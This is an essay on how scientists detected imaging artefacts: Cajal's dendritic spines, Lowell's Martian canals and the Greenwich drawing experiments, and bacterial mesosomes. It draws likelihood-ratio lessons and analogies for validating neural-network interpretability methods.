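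Their suspicion was reasonable, since the stain works by precipitation and often leaves deposits where they don't belong. But Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 surviving slides from Golgi's laboratory and found spines on some neurons of the cerebral cortex and on Purkinje cells, although other neurons looked smooth. They think he probably mistook the spines for artefacts. If so, he left them out to correct what he thought was a flaw, much as Albinus corrected the skeleton in his atlas, and readers of the drawings could not tell that anything was missing.

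Cajal's main argument that the spines were real, not crystals, was that they appeared on the same parts of the dendrites in every species he examined. They never appeared on the cell body, the first stretch of the axon or the thick bases of the dendrites, where crystals forming at random should also have landed. *The discovery of dendritic spines by Cajal* (Yuste, 2015) lists further arguments, including that spines do not look like crystals under higher magnification and that some have a visible neck.

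These arguments are strong evidence against random deposits, but weaker evidence against a systematic artefact. If silver chromate tended to crystallise mainly on the surface of thin dendrites, the crystals would also have a constant position. A variant called the Golgi-Cox method also showed spines, but it too begins with potassium dichromate and fills cells with a metallic deposit, so it might have had the same fault. Methods that share a source of error can give the same wrong result, as microbiologists later found with structures called mesosomes.

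A stain with different chemistry would provide a better test. In 1886, the German scientist Paul Ehrlich found that methylene blue colours nerve fibres when injected into the blood vessels of a living animal. The resulting images resemble Golgi's, but the method uses no silver. In 1895, Meyer reported that a version of this technique showed no spines.

The strength of this result as evidence against spines depends on how often methylene blue would miss real ones. If spines were silver deposits, the dye would never show them. If the dye would miss real spines only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favor of real spines is 0.05 ÷ 1 = 0.05, and a reader who was 50% confident that spines are real should drop to about 5%. If it would miss them 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95, and the same reader should drop only to about 49%.

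Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure, but the dendrites came out so pale that any real spines would have been invisible. He then adopted Dogiel's technique of applying the dye to thin, fresh slices and the physiologist Albrecht Bethe's use of ammonium molybdate to keep the dye in place during later steps. With these changes the spines appeared, and Cajal published the result in 1896. Other researchers confirmed it in 1900 and 1904.

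A critic could object that Cajal adjusted the method until it gave him the picture he wanted. Smilkov and colleagues ran a similar risk when they tuned their heatmaps by eye. Cajal's adjustment is easier to defend because anyone could see that the dendrites were too pale, whatever they believed about spines, and because he took the remedies from other researchers. The later confirmations also make it less likely that he picked a few unrepresentative slides. A stricter test would have fixed the new procedure in advance and checked that the dye left the cell body and the start of the axon smooth, as the silver did.

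The same check applies to interpretability. If one method finds a feature in a network and a second method doesn't, the second result is evidence against the feature only if the second method can find such features where they are known to exist. Researchers can test this by training a network to contain a particular feature and running the second method on it.

In 1901, Golgi published a drawing of part of the hippocampus in which the dendrites have spines. DeFelipe infers that the methylene-blue results had probably convinced him that spines were real. But Golgi did not mention the spines in the text, and he used the drawing to illustrate his network of axons. In his Nobel lecture he still gave spines little weight, because he had seen similar projections on axons and on glia, the brain's supporting cells. If spines occurred on axons too, Cajal's argument from position would be weaker. Bentivoglio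 and colleagues think the projections Golgi saw on axons were probably ordinary swellings.

Researchers who accepted that spines were real still disagreed about what they were. Bethe drew them much as Cajal did, but thought they were the starting points of a network running between the cells. The anatomist Hans Held thought they were the ends of axons, only partly stained and fused to the dendrite. In 1933, Cajal replied to Held that certain stains for the fine fibrils inside neurons show the thinnest axon endings but never show spines, so spines could not be axon endings. This negative result was more informative than Meyer's because the stains did show axon endings. However, according to Yuste, Cajal had earlier argued that spines were real partly because stains of this kind could show them. Unless Cajal meant different stains, the two arguments conflict.

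### How the neuron doctrine won acceptance

The neuron doctrine holds that the nervous system consists of separate cells that influence one another where they touch. Bock describes evidence for it that predates Cajal's work:

- In 1886, Wilhelm His reported that the nervous system of the human embryo begins as a mass of independent cells. He had used haematoxylin.
- In January 1887, August Forel published experiments in which he cut bundles of nerve fibres and looked for the cells that degenerated. The damage was confined to the cells whose fibres he had cut.
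- Also in 1887, Fridtjof Nansen, later famous as a polar explorer, reported that he had found no definite joins between nerve cells in simple sea animals. He had travelled to Pavia to learn more about the black reaction.

Forel's result is especially useful because it does not depend on how a point of contact looks. If neighbouring cells were continuous, damage to one would be more likely to spread to the next.

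These studies did not end the debate, and few foreign anatomists read Cajal's papers, which were in Spanish. In October 1889, Cajal took his slides to a meeting of the German Anatomical Society in Berlin and showed them under several microscopes, including his own. The anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten, who was there, later recalled that Cajal met with smiles of disbelief until he dragged Kölliker into a corner to look. A few months later, Kölliker confirmed the findings.

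A slide is better evidence than a drawing because a viewer can change the focus, follow a fibre through the tissue and check whether the artist left something out. But Cajal chose which slides to bring, so they may not have been representative. Kölliker reduced that risk by repeating the work with Cajal's procedure, though he could not rule out a fault in the stain because he used the same one. He also did not accept all of Cajal's findings, and still regarded spines as artefacts in 1896.

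In 1891, the Berlin anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer reviewed the recent research in six articles for a German medical weekly and introduced the word "neuron". Cajal later complained that Waldeyer had not studied the connections himself, but merely popularised the work and invented a word. The complaint is partly fair, because a review adds no new observations and should not have persuaded a reader who already knew the studies. But most doctors did not know them, and Waldeyer gave them a summary of evidence from several methods.

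By the end of the century, the neuron doctrine was the most widely accepted account of the nervous system. Kölliker's reputation and Waldeyer's convenient new word helped to spread it, but they could have helped a false theory just as well. The physiologist Charles Sherrington, who introduced the word "synapse" for the point of contact in 1897, was more cautious in *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*. He noted that signals pass through the spinal cord's reflex pathways in only one direction. A surface between the cells could help to explain this, and he wrote that microscopy "on the whole" supported the existence of such a surface.

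Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, argues that new tools have played only a minor part in neuroscience's major conceptual changes. The history of the black reaction partly supports this, since the stain was available for 15 years before Cajal's first paper on it, and Golgi, who invented it, drew the opposite conclusion from Cajal's. But Cajal could hardly have made his case in Berlin without it.

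### Why Golgi still disagreed in 1906

In his Nobel lecture, Golgi acknowledged that most anatomists, physiologists and pathologists supported the neuron doctrine, though he thought it was going out of favour. He said he could not follow them because of "one concrete anatomical fact", the diffuse nerve network. He insisted that he had observed this network, not hypothesised it.

Golgi then went through the doctrine's claims about development, structure and function. He argued that the cells of an embryo might seem independent only because nobody could yet show the connections between them. Anatomists had once thought skin cells were independent, until better methods revealed fine fibrils linking them. On structure, he held that every kind of nerve cell contributed fibres to his network. He also argued that a single fibre can connect with an enormous number of cells, so cells must act in groups.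 He was not persuaded by experiments in which cut fibres degenerated, because he thought such damage affected whole regions. He also suggested that dendrites help to nourish the cell, because he had seen some end on blood vessels.

Golgi was careful with evidence that favoured his side. The Hungarian anatomist István Apáthy had reported fibrils running from one nerve cell to another in worms, but Golgi refused to assume that the same was true of vertebrates. He also granted that a signal could pass between fibres that lie close together without fusing. This concession made his theory harder to test, because a dense network of fibres that only touch would look the same as Cajal's separate cells. He still said that the network proved the "anatomical and functional continuity" of nerve cells.

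In his argument about embryos, Golgi also demanded proof that there were no hidden connections, which no microscope of the time could provide. By the same standard, he would have had to prove that the fibres in his network were continuous.

Cajal also protected his theory from counterexamples. In his own lecture, he said that in 25 years he had never met a fact that contradicted it. He had searched for joined fibres with many stains and found none as clear as the free endings. But he added that any real joins were accidents or perhaps deformities and would count for almost nothing against so many free endings. Someone prepared to dismiss exceptions this way is less likely to report one. His best evidence was that free endings kept appearing in different parts of the nervous system and with chemically different stains. He admitted that his claims could go no further than the methods of his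 day and that a future stain might reveal finer connections.

### What electron microscopes added

Some researchers continued to defend the reticular theory, and Cajal published another long reply to them in 1933, the year before he died. The decisive images came in the 1950s from electron microscopes, which show far smaller details than light microscopes can. George Palade and Sanford Palay in one group, and Eduardo De Robertis and Stanley Bennett in another, examined synapses directly and found that the two neurons at a synapse do not join. According to DeFelipe, the space between them, now called the synaptic cleft, is about 10 to 20 nanometres wide.

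An image of a gap between cells is the evidence that the earlier pictures of contacts lacked. Continuous fibres should have no gap between them, so such an image is much more probable if the cells are separate. Most anatomists had accepted the neuron doctrine about sixty years before anyone saw this gap. Forel's experiments and the many free endings gave them good reasons to accept it, but the slides that won over Kölliker in Berlin could not show whether two touching cells had fused.

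The new images did not refute all of Golgi's beliefs. His view that nerve cells act in large groups could still be right, because cells can act together across a gap. A 2023 review in *Brain Structure and Function* goes further and calls the two men's views "highly complementary". That is generous to Golgi, since the main dispute was over whether nerve cells are continuous, and the gap is direct evidence that they are not.

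In 1959, the anatomist George Gray published electron-microscope images of synapses on spines. *Fine structure of synapses on dendritic spines*, a 2014 review, explains that the images showed that the spine's head is the receiving side of the synapse, with a thicker dense layer at its membrane than on the sending side. Heck and Benavides-Piccione (2015), in *Dendritic spines*, call this the definitive confirmation of Cajal's proposal that axons make contact with spines, which Held had mistaken for the ends of axons.

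Researchers still had to show synapses on the spines of neurons stained by Golgi's method. The silver chromate inside such a neuron is so dense that it hides the layer at the membrane. In 1977, Alfonso Fairén and colleagues found a way to replace the silver chromate with fine gold particles, which mark the cell but leave the details visible. Researchers could then find a stained neuron under a light microscope and examine the synapses on its spines under an electron microscope. DeFelipe reports that almost all spines have at least one synapse.

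## Photographs of canals on Mars

From 1877, some astronomers drew straight lines on Mars that others could not see. Anatomists who doubted Cajal could stain their own slices of brain and look, but astronomers who doubted these drawings could get no closer to Mars than about 56 million kilometres. In 1905, Percival Lowell's observatory in Arizona photographed the planet to end the argument. The photographs were too small and coarse to show whether a dark streak was a line or a row of separate spots.

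### Lines drawn from glimpses

Giovanni Schiaparelli, director of the Brera Observatory in Milan, reported lines on Mars in 1877. He called them *canali*, which can mean channels, but the English translation was "canals". He later reported that some were double. In 1893 he wrote that nobody needed to suppose intelligent beings had made them.

Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, told a Boston audience in May 1894 that the lines were probably the work of intelligent beings, just before he left for his new observatory at Flagstaff (Putnam and Sheehan, 2021, *A complicated relationship*). After about a month of observing, he had a full theory that Martians were irrigating a drying planet and that the visible lines were strips of vegetation along their canals.

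On 19 June, Lowell wrote in his logbook, "With the best will in the world, I can certainly see no canals." In August he suspected a great many, "all too fugitive" to draw with confidence. By November he could see a web of lines around one dark spot "because I know it is there". Most canals were visible only for an instant, when the air steadied. Lowell's map of that year's observations has 184 named canals, but it does not show which ones he had only glimpsed.

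In September 1894, Edward Emerson Barnard examined Mars in good conditions at Lick Observatory in California. His telescope had a lens 36 inches across, twice the width of Lowell's largest at the time. He saw a vast amount of detail, some of it streaky, but no straight narrow lines. In *Mars* (1895), Lowell called steady air essential and the size of the telescope "a very secondary matter". He later told Schiaparelli that Barnard had a sensitive eye, whereas seeing canals required an acute one. Because Lowell could blame either the air or the observer's eye, hardly any failure to see the canals could count as evidence against them.

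### The Greenwich schoolboys

Walter Maunder, an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, suggested in 1894 that the canals were "the summation of a complexity of detail" too small to see separately. He tested the idea with Joseph Evans, headmaster of the nearby Royal Hospital School. Their paper, *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars* (1903), reports 13 experiments on boys, mostly aged 12 to 14, who knew nothing about Mars or the dispute. Typically, about 20 boys sat at measured distances from a disc 3 to 6 inches wide and copied it. The experimenters told them to draw everything they could see and be sure of, gave no hint about lines, and watched to make sure they worked independently.

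The results depended on what the disc contained:

| Markings on the disc | Boys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines of the dark regions only | 19 | No boy drew a canal |
| Outlines and six black dots | 20 | Five boys, all in one row, joined dots with lines |
| Lowell's map with its round spots and three faint, short canals | 20 | Every boy drew extra canals |
| Lowell's map with its canals but no round spots | 11 | Ten boys drew the canals |
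| Lowell's map with short wavy lines in place of canals | 10 | Most boys drew canals, one of them about 18 |

The number of canals the boys drew also depended on their distance from the disc. In another set of experiments, the disc had small irregular marks and winding, river-like ones. Boys 25½ feet away drew an average of five canals each, though only three boys were at that distance. Eleven boys at 37½ feet averaged 1.27. The average at 17 feet was 3.25, but Evans and Maunder thought those boys were too close to confuse the details, so that count probably includes some winding marks drawn correctly. Lines were most common slightly beyond the distance of clear vision, where a boy could tell that something was on the disc but could not make out its shape, and saw scattered marks as a line.

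Three of these boys drew the same short canal, which was not on Schiaparelli's maps. Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after its discoverer. The boys also agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the disc. They made the same mistake because they were looking at the same marks with similar eyes. Readers of an atlas can make the same mistake because they were trained the same way, but these boys had no such training.

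Some of the resemblance to published maps came from the design of the experiments. Evans and Maunder put the six dots roughly where astronomers had mapped "lakes", and made the wavy lines radiate from the places where Lowell had drawn round spots. A boy who joined these marks was likely to reproduce part of a published map, but Evans and Maunder had not planned Allen's Canal.

Evans and Maunder considered the test with real canals especially important. The eye detects a thin line far more easily than a dot, so they argued that if Mars had such lines, every observer would see them. Lowell's trial supports the premise. He could see a telegraph wire against the sky from 1,800 feet away, when it appeared only 0.69 arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while the boys usually missed a black dot less than 40 arcseconds wide. Their conclusion is less certain, because lines on Mars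 might be much fainter than lines on paper.

Lowell mocked the experiment as the "Small Boy Theory". He suspected that someone had asked the boys leading questions, although the published instructions and the lack of canals on the bare outlines count against this. He also pointed out that the French astronomer Camille Flammarion had repeated the experiment with French schoolboys, inserting spaced dots, and that none drew a false line. The objection is fair, but Lowell gave no distances, and only one of the four rows of boys in Greenwich had joined the six dots. His main reply was that the canals, when well seen, were far above the limit of vision, and that an experienced observer could tell a real line from a false one.

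### What the plates could show

Photographs seemed to offer a record of Mars that didn't depend on the observer, in keeping with the ideal of mechanical objectivity. In 1905, Lowell's assistant Carl Lampland took about 700 images of Mars through the observatory's 24-inch telescope. Each exposure lasted several seconds, long enough for moving air to blur the image, whereas an observer at the eyepiece could wait for a moment when the air was steady. Lowell thought the eye was at least ten times better than the camera at detecting planetary detail.

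Percival Lowell wanted the photographs mainly to persuade other people. In his 1906 Royal Society paper, *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, he wrote that the observers themselves did not need such proof. He wanted the canals to "write their own record" so that other scientists could judge.

There was little for them to judge. Mars was 17 arcseconds wide in the sky, or 0.0000824 radians, and the telescope had an effective focal length of 143 feet, or 43.6 metres. The width of the image on the plate is the product of the two:

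43.6 m × 0.0000824 = 0.0036 m, or 3.6 mm

Lowell estimated that the larger canals were 15 to 20 miles wide, on a planet about 4,200 miles across. Even with perfect air and a perfect lens, a canal 20 miles wide would be about 0.017 mm wide on the photographic plate. Lowell counted 38 canals on the plates, fewer than a tenth of the roughly 400 his observatory had reported by eye.

Most readers could not check the original photographs. Scientific American's *The Latest Photograph of the Planet Mars* said that the canals were "plainly visible" on the plate but would "not bear printing processes", so readers had to rely on captions, drawings and the word of people who had seen the originals. The headline of a newspaper report, *Canals of Mars*, said that photographs had established "apparent artificial construction" and that the camera was more sensitive than the human eye. Lowell believed the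 eye was more sensitive, and even a perfect photograph of a line could not show who had made it.

Experts who had good copies also disagreed. In 1905, Schiaparelli was astonished that anyone could photograph such detail. In January 1909, he compared his copy of a 1907 photograph with a picture that the astronomer Eugène Antoniadi had published from another photograph of the same date. Schiaparelli found far more in his copy, including several double canals and a tangle of lines. He later learned that one photograph came from Flagstaff and the other from Chile. When Lowell asked him to explain the photographs to the world, Schiaparelli predicted that sceptics would say the "old owl" of Milan had seen double through his telescope and now saw double through his spectacles.

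Schiaparelli then had a microscope made and examined dozens of images. In July he warned Lowell that specks of dust and filaments in the plate's light-sensitive coating could look like canals and the round spots that Lowell called oases. He suggested comparing prints from different negatives, because a detail that appears on prints from two negatives is almost certainly real, while one that appears on several prints from a single negative remains doubtful, since the fault may be in the negative.

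By September he had found worse problems. Many discs had bright lines that he took for cracks in the coating, and a crack in a negative would print as a dark line that looked like a canal. On some discs the lines formed a pattern like Scottish plaid, which contradicted every drawing made at a telescope. He concluded that much of the detail in the photographs was not on Mars.

Lowell noticed that successive images on one plate could show different canals, such as the Euphrates in one and the Sitacus in the next. He compared this to the glimpses an observer gets. But random flaws in the coating would also differ from image to image, so the variation did not favour his view.

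Schiaparelli's test guards against flaws in a single negative, but not against blurring. Moving air can smear a row of irregular spots on Mars into the same streak on every negative. A streak that everyone can see on several negatives is therefore good evidence of something dark on Mars, but its likelihood ratio for a continuous line over a row of spots is close to 1.

### Meudon and Mariner 4

Antoniadi had drawn canals himself in the 1890s. On 20 September 1909, he observed Mars through the 33-inch telescope at Meudon, near Paris, where the air was exceptionally steady for several hours. Putnam and Sheehan quote him describing a "prodigious and bewildering amount" of irregular detail, "all held steadily". Where Schiaparelli had drawn canals, Antoniadi found irregular trails, jagged edges of shading or isolated dark patches. According to Planète Mars' *Il y a 100 ans Eugène Antoniadi tuait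 les canaux*, he telegraphed Lowell that the Meudon telescope was too powerful to show canals.

Antoniadi's evidence also consisted of an expert's drawings, but it was better than Lowell's because he had a steady view and the two theories made different predictions about what he should see. If the lines were real, a larger telescope in steady air should have made them sharper, and Lowell himself said that they looked finer as conditions improved. If the eye was joining separate details, the lines should have broken up, which is what Antoniadi saw.

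McKim (2009), in *E.-M. Antoniadi, 1870~1944*, points out that Antoniadi's drawings agreed with photographs E. C. Slipher took at Lowell's own observatory, whereas Lowell's sketches of the same part of Mars did not agree with Antoniadi's drawings. The photographs were an independent check that could help to choose between drawings, though they could not settle what every fine streak was. McKim thinks Antoniadi was also lucky, because a dust storm had just covered much of Mars and the fresh bright dust probably made small dark patches stand out.

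Photographs taken at the Pic du Midi observatory in 1909 showed no canals either, according to another talk at IWCMO (2009), the conference where McKim spoke. A photograph can miss a fine line, so this is weaker evidence than Antoniadi's observations. But Lowell could not easily make that objection, because he had counted 38 canals on his own plates.

Lowell said that Antoniadi did not know how to observe, and he defended the canals until his death in 1916. As late as 1962, Slipher wrote that photographs of them "should remove all doubt" (quoted in Achieving the Dream's *A Martian Controversy*). Three years later, the American spacecraft Mariner 4 flew within about 10,000 kilometres of Mars, close enough that a canal 15 miles wide would have been easy to distinguish from a row of spots. Its pictures showed a cratered, Moon-like surface and no canals. They covered only about 1% of the planet,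 but later spacecraft photographed the rest and found no network of canals.

### Skill or shared illusion

Lowell reasonably claimed that practice and good air let an observer see more, since doctors learn to read recordings that beginners can't interpret. But an observer who reports more lines each year may be gaining a skill or settling into an illusion. Lowell said he could recognise a real line by its strength, its return to the same place and "a peculiar sense of reality". The boys' false canals also tended to appear in the same places, because the marks that caused them did not move.

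A better test would use discs whose contents the experimenter knows, much as a randomised baseline uses a network known to have learned nothing. Some discs would have real lines and others only scattered spots, and observers would draw each disc without knowing which kind it was. Skilled observers should draw lines only on the discs that have them, while people subject to the illusion would draw lines on both kinds.

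In the Greenwich experiment, ten of the 11 boys shown a disc with real lines drew them, and all 20 shown the disc with Lowell's round spots drew extra lines. The likelihood ratio for a real line over spots is therefore about 0.91 ÷ 1.00 = 0.91, so a line in a boy's drawing was no evidence that the disc had a line rather than spots. It was good evidence that the disc had some marking there, because none of the 19 boys who saw only outlines drew a canal. These figures are approximate because the seating varied and the disc with spots also had three faint canals.

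Evans and Maunder also moved seven boys to the back row after the boys had drawn the same disc from closer. These seven reported more canals than the boys who had sat there earlier. Memory may explain part of this, though one boy added a canal he had not drawn before. The disc had no canals, so practice had made the boys less accurate. Nobody had told them which lines were false, and nobody could tell Lowell's observers either, whereas doctors who misread a brain recording can learn from what happens to the patient.

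The boys were beginners looking with the naked eye, so their drawings show that a shared illusion was possible, but not that Lowell's staff had one. Finding that out would have required giving his staff the same test. Lowell's trial with the telegraph wire came close. He reported that observers could tell a real wire from an imagined one above a certain thickness. But they saw the wire against empty sky, which resembles the disc with bare outlines, where the boys also did well. The trial did not test whether an observer can tell a line from a row of spots.

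Agreement among Lowell's staff was also weak evidence. Sheehan (2019), in *Treading Carefully*, reports that Lowell dismissed his assistant Andrew Douglass in 1901 for questioning the markings on Mars and especially Venus. If doubters leave, those who remain will tend to agree whether or not the lines are real.

Venus gave Lowell something close to a blank disc to observe. Thick cloud hides its surface, and other observers had seen only vague markings. In 1896, Lowell reported dark spokes around a central hub and called them "surprisingly distinct". Only his secretary saw anything similar. Lowell credited the air at Flagstaff for their clarity, but in 1899 he drew the spokes just as clearly through a 7-inch telescope near sea level in Massachusetts. His contemporaries could not rule out such markings, but Venus has none, so the drawings show that he could see distinct lines that were not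 there.

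## Mesosomes, a bacterial structure created by specimen preparation

From 1953, electron microscopes showed pockets of folded membrane inside many bacteria. Microbiologists named them mesosomes, found them in many laboratories, and suggested that they helped cells divide, produce energy or copy their DNA. By the early 1980s, most had accepted that the chemicals used to prepare the bacteria caused the folds. A microbiologist who doubted mesosomes could change one step of the preparation and look again, whereas Lowell's critics could only wait for steadier air or a larger telescope.

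### Preparing a cell for the electron microscope

An electron microscope passes a beam of electrons through a specimen in a vacuum, so the specimen has to be dry. It also has to be very thin, because electrons penetrate poorly. Kondo and Hipkaeo (2025), in *Lessons from Literature of Prominent Pioneers in the Early Days*, put the limit at about 0.08 micrometres, whereas the cutting machines made for light microscopy produced slices more than 1 micrometre thick. During the 1950s, microscopists developed a sequence of steps to make soft, wet cells dry, firm and thin. Each step can alter the cell:

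- Fixation stops the cell's chemistry and holds its parts in place. Osmium tetroxide fixes mainly lipids, the fatty molecules in membranes, and glutaraldehyde links proteins together. Either chemical can also cause a cell to lose some of its membrane material.
- Dehydration removes the water. As water dries, its surface tension can pull delicate structures out of shape, and rinsing with alcohol can wash out more lipid.
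- Embedding fills the specimen with a liquid plastic that sets hard, so that it survives the knife, the vacuum and the beam. An early plastic, methacrylate, could create artefacts of its own, according to The Scientist's *50 years ago in microscopy*.
- Staining adds heavy metals such as lead and uranium, which scatter electrons and make parts of the cell look dark. Parts that do not take up the metal may stay invisible.

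Damage to a specimen can even make a picture clearer. In 1945, Keith Porter and colleagues photographed whole cells and saw a lace-like network inside them. Kondo and Hipkaeo think the network stood out partly because long fixation and washing had accidentally removed some of the protein around it. The network was real and is now called the endoplasmic reticulum. Microscopists confirmed it by comparing whole cells with thin slices of many tissues, and biochemists matched it to material they had already separated from broken cells.

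### From peripheral bodies to organelles

George Chapman and James Hillier saw dense bodies in thin slices of *Bacillus cereus* in 1953. These "peripheral bodies" lay close to the new wall that forms across a dividing cell, so Chapman and Hillier guessed that the bodies helped build it. Philip Fitz-James recognised similar bodies as folded membrane and in 1960 named them "mesosomes", after their position in the middle of the cell. Woutera van Iterson called them chondrioids because she supposed they were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

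The idea that mesosomes took part in cell division fitted an influential theory. Animal cells have a spindle of fibres that pulls copied chromosomes apart, but nobody had found one in bacteria. In 1963, François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, and that the membrane separates the two copies by growing between them. Antoinette Ryter then examined series of slices through *Bacillus subtilis* and concluded that mesosomes connect the DNA to the membrane and split in two when the DNA does. *Escherichia coli* has no comparable mesosomes, so Ryter and colleagues suggested that its DNA is attached directly to the membrane.

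The theory also influenced how people read the pictures. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a former student in the Amsterdam laboratory, van Iterson took threads of DNA running towards the membrane as confirmation of Jacob's model.

By 1974, the list of proposed functions also included secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation. Higgins and Daneo-Moore note in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* that researchers had based most of these proposals on the location and number of mesosomes they saw. Biochemical support was scarce because nobody had found an enzyme or other chemical unique to mesosomes. Biochemists therefore could not reliably tell whether they had purified mesosomes, and could not provide the kind of confirmation that the endoplasmic reticulum had received.

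Many laboratories that reproduced mesosomes fixed their bacteria in similar ways. In 1958, Ryter and Eduard Kellenberger published a procedure based on osmium tetroxide that gave consistent pictures and became standard. According to The Scientist, other papers cited it 915 times between 1961 and 1980. A common procedure lets laboratories compare results, but if osmium tetroxide folds membranes, every laboratory that uses it will see the folds.

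### Nanninga's comparison of fixed and frozen cells

Freezing let microscopists avoid chemical fixation. In freeze-fracturing, a microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the resulting replica. The method's inventors found that frozen yeast could resume growing after it thawed, which suggested that freezing had not badly damaged it.

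Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, at first seemed to confirm that mesosomes existed with this kind of method. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) described their outer and inner surfaces and their close association with the DNA. But he continued to compare cells frozen directly with cells fixed in osmium tetroxide before freezing. In 1971, he reported numerous mesosomes in the fixed cells and only a few in young unfixed ones.

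This comparison is more informative than another picture of a fixed cell because only one step differed. Any distortion from freezing, cracking or coating should have affected both groups, so it could not easily explain a difference between them. If mesosomes were real and equally visible in both groups, leaving out the osmium should have made little difference. A randomised baseline applies the same logic to an interpretability image by changing only the network's weights. Features that look meaningful can appear even when those weights are randomised.

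Nanninga considered two explanations for his result. Either mesosomes existed but needed fixation to stabilise them, or fixation created them by affecting the membranes. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, Nanninga (2023) recalls that he believed the second but ended the 1971 paper with only a mild warning that "some care is needed". When he presented the work at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility".

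His critics did have a reasonable scientific objection. Freeze-fracturing might have missed a real structure, just as methylene blue at first failed to show Cajal's dendritic spines. Microbiologists had to find out whether freeze-fracturing could show a mesosome in an unfixed cell.

### Higgins and Daneo-Moore's defence

Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore tested the objection by counting mesosomes in *Streptococcus faecalis* after different treatments. They usually examined at least 50 cells per treatment, all broken lengthwise through the middle. In fractures of unfixed cells, they saw mesosomes in 5.3% on average, about 92% less often than in fixed cells. Freeze-fracturing could clearly show mesosomes in fixed cells, since it revealed them in 72% of cells fixed in glutaraldehyde, close to the 78% seen in thin slices.

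They then added glycerol, a syrupy liquid, to some of the cells before freezing:

| Percentage of fractured cells with mesosomes | No glycerol | 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled, unfixed cells | 6% | 50% |
| Cells fixed in glutaraldehyde | 72% | 63% |

Glycerol greatly increased the number of mesosomes counted in unfixed cells but not in fixed ones. Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that the mesosomes had been present before treatment. They proposed that a crack usually cuts straight across an unfixed mesosome, which makes it hard to distinguish from its surroundings. Fixation or glycerol would make the crack follow the mesosome's surface and reveal it. As evidence, they noted that mesosomes lay in about the same places in glycerol-treated cells as in fixed cells.

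These figures would look much the same if fixation and glycerol each caused the membrane to fold. Both treatments might tend to fold it at the same places, and adding glycerol to fixed cells would do little because most of them would already have folds. The figures therefore provide little evidence for deciding whether glycerol reveals mesosomes or creates them. Higgins and Daneo-Moore also found that neither glycerol nor glutaraldehyde changed how often a crack followed the surface of the cell's ordinary membrane. To explain how glycerol could reveal mesosomes, they had to suppose that the mesosome's membrane behaved differently.

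Higgins and Daneo-Moore ruled out one way in which fixation could create mesosomes. If a fixative stopped some of a cell's chemistry before the rest, the cell might briefly continue to build membrane. They gave the bacteria radioactive ingredients for DNA, RNA, proteins and lipids, and found that both fixatives quickly stopped the cells from making these molecules. But a chemical can also fold membrane that the cell has already made.

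The osmium tetroxide figures also involved a selection effect. Higgins and Daneo-Moore reported mesosomes in about 65% of osmium-fixed cells after freeze-fracturing, but this figure came from the cleanest fractures. Osmium-fixed cells usually fractured badly, and in most experiments the frequency was only 8 to 14%. Choosing clean fractures was sensible because smeared ones hide detail, and thin slices of osmium-fixed cells gave a similar frequency of 66 to 68%. Still, the comparison between unfixed and glutaraldehyde-fixed cells is more secure.

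### Sections of frozen, unstained bacteria

Opinion remained divided in the mid-1970s. The title of a 1975 review called mesosomes "membranous bacterial organelles", while the title of a 1976 paper by Manuel Silva and colleagues asked whether they were real structures or artefacts. According to Nanninga, Silva's group did extensive microscopic and biochemical experiments on how the structure of mesosomes varied after chemical fixation. This work extended the comparison of fixed and unfixed cells to cells fixed under different conditions. If a structure's size or shape depends on the fixative, an image can't be taken as a record of that size or shape in the living cell, though the structure itself may still exist.

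In 1981, Hans Ebersold, Jean-Louis Cordier and Peter Lüthy used rapid freezing and called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in their paper's title. Rapid freezing gives membranes less time to rearrange than chemical fixation does. For example, Higgins and Daneo-Moore typically kept their bacteria in fixative for 30 to 60 minutes.

The method that best answered the defence of mesosomes avoided both chemical fixation and cracking. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) cut thin sections of bacteria that were still frozen and full of water, and looked at them without stain. They confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts, which appeared "in large numbers during osmium fixation". The visibility of a membrane in a section doesn't depend on the path of a crack. The images resolved details of about 3 nanometres in the bacterial envelope and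 showed the 5.5-nanometre-wide cell membrane of *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the method should have been able to show a mesosome, which consists of folded membrane.

Frozen sections have flaws too. Cutting damages them severely, but the damage always lines up with the direction of the knife, so Dubochet and colleagues could recognise it. They also added glucose to prevent freezing damage, so the cells were not completely untreated. But if glucose acted as glycerol did in the earlier study, it would have produced or revealed mesosomes.

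The same images show why a structure can be real even if it disappears when a preparation step is left out. The nucleoid, the region that contains a bacterium's DNA, has a sharp outline after conventional preparation. In frozen sections of rapidly growing bacteria, it was only a vague central area of about the same density as the rest of the cell. Fixation or staining made it clearer, as they might have done for mesosomes if those were real. Genetics and chemistry provide ample evidence that bacteria have DNA, so the comparison casts doubt only on the nucleoid's sharp outline. Mesosomes had no such evidence from outside microscopy, so there was little reason to believe in them once they disappeared.

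### Rasmussen, Culp and Hudson on robustness

Philosophers call a result robust when several independent methods agree on it. The usual argument for trusting such results is that different methods are unlikely to produce the same artefact. In 1993, Nicolas Rasmussen argued that mesosomes are a counterexample. In Culp's summary of his case (*Defending Robustness*, 1994), microscopists spent 15 years treating images from a variety of preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes, then decided that those techniques had created them.

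Rasmussen also saw an "experimenter's regress", a circular problem that the sociologist Harry Collins had described in disputes over gravitational waves. Researchers judge a method by whether it gives the right result, but they need a working method to know what the right result is. A believer in mesosomes could therefore say that freeze-fracturing missed them, while a sceptic could say that fixation created them.

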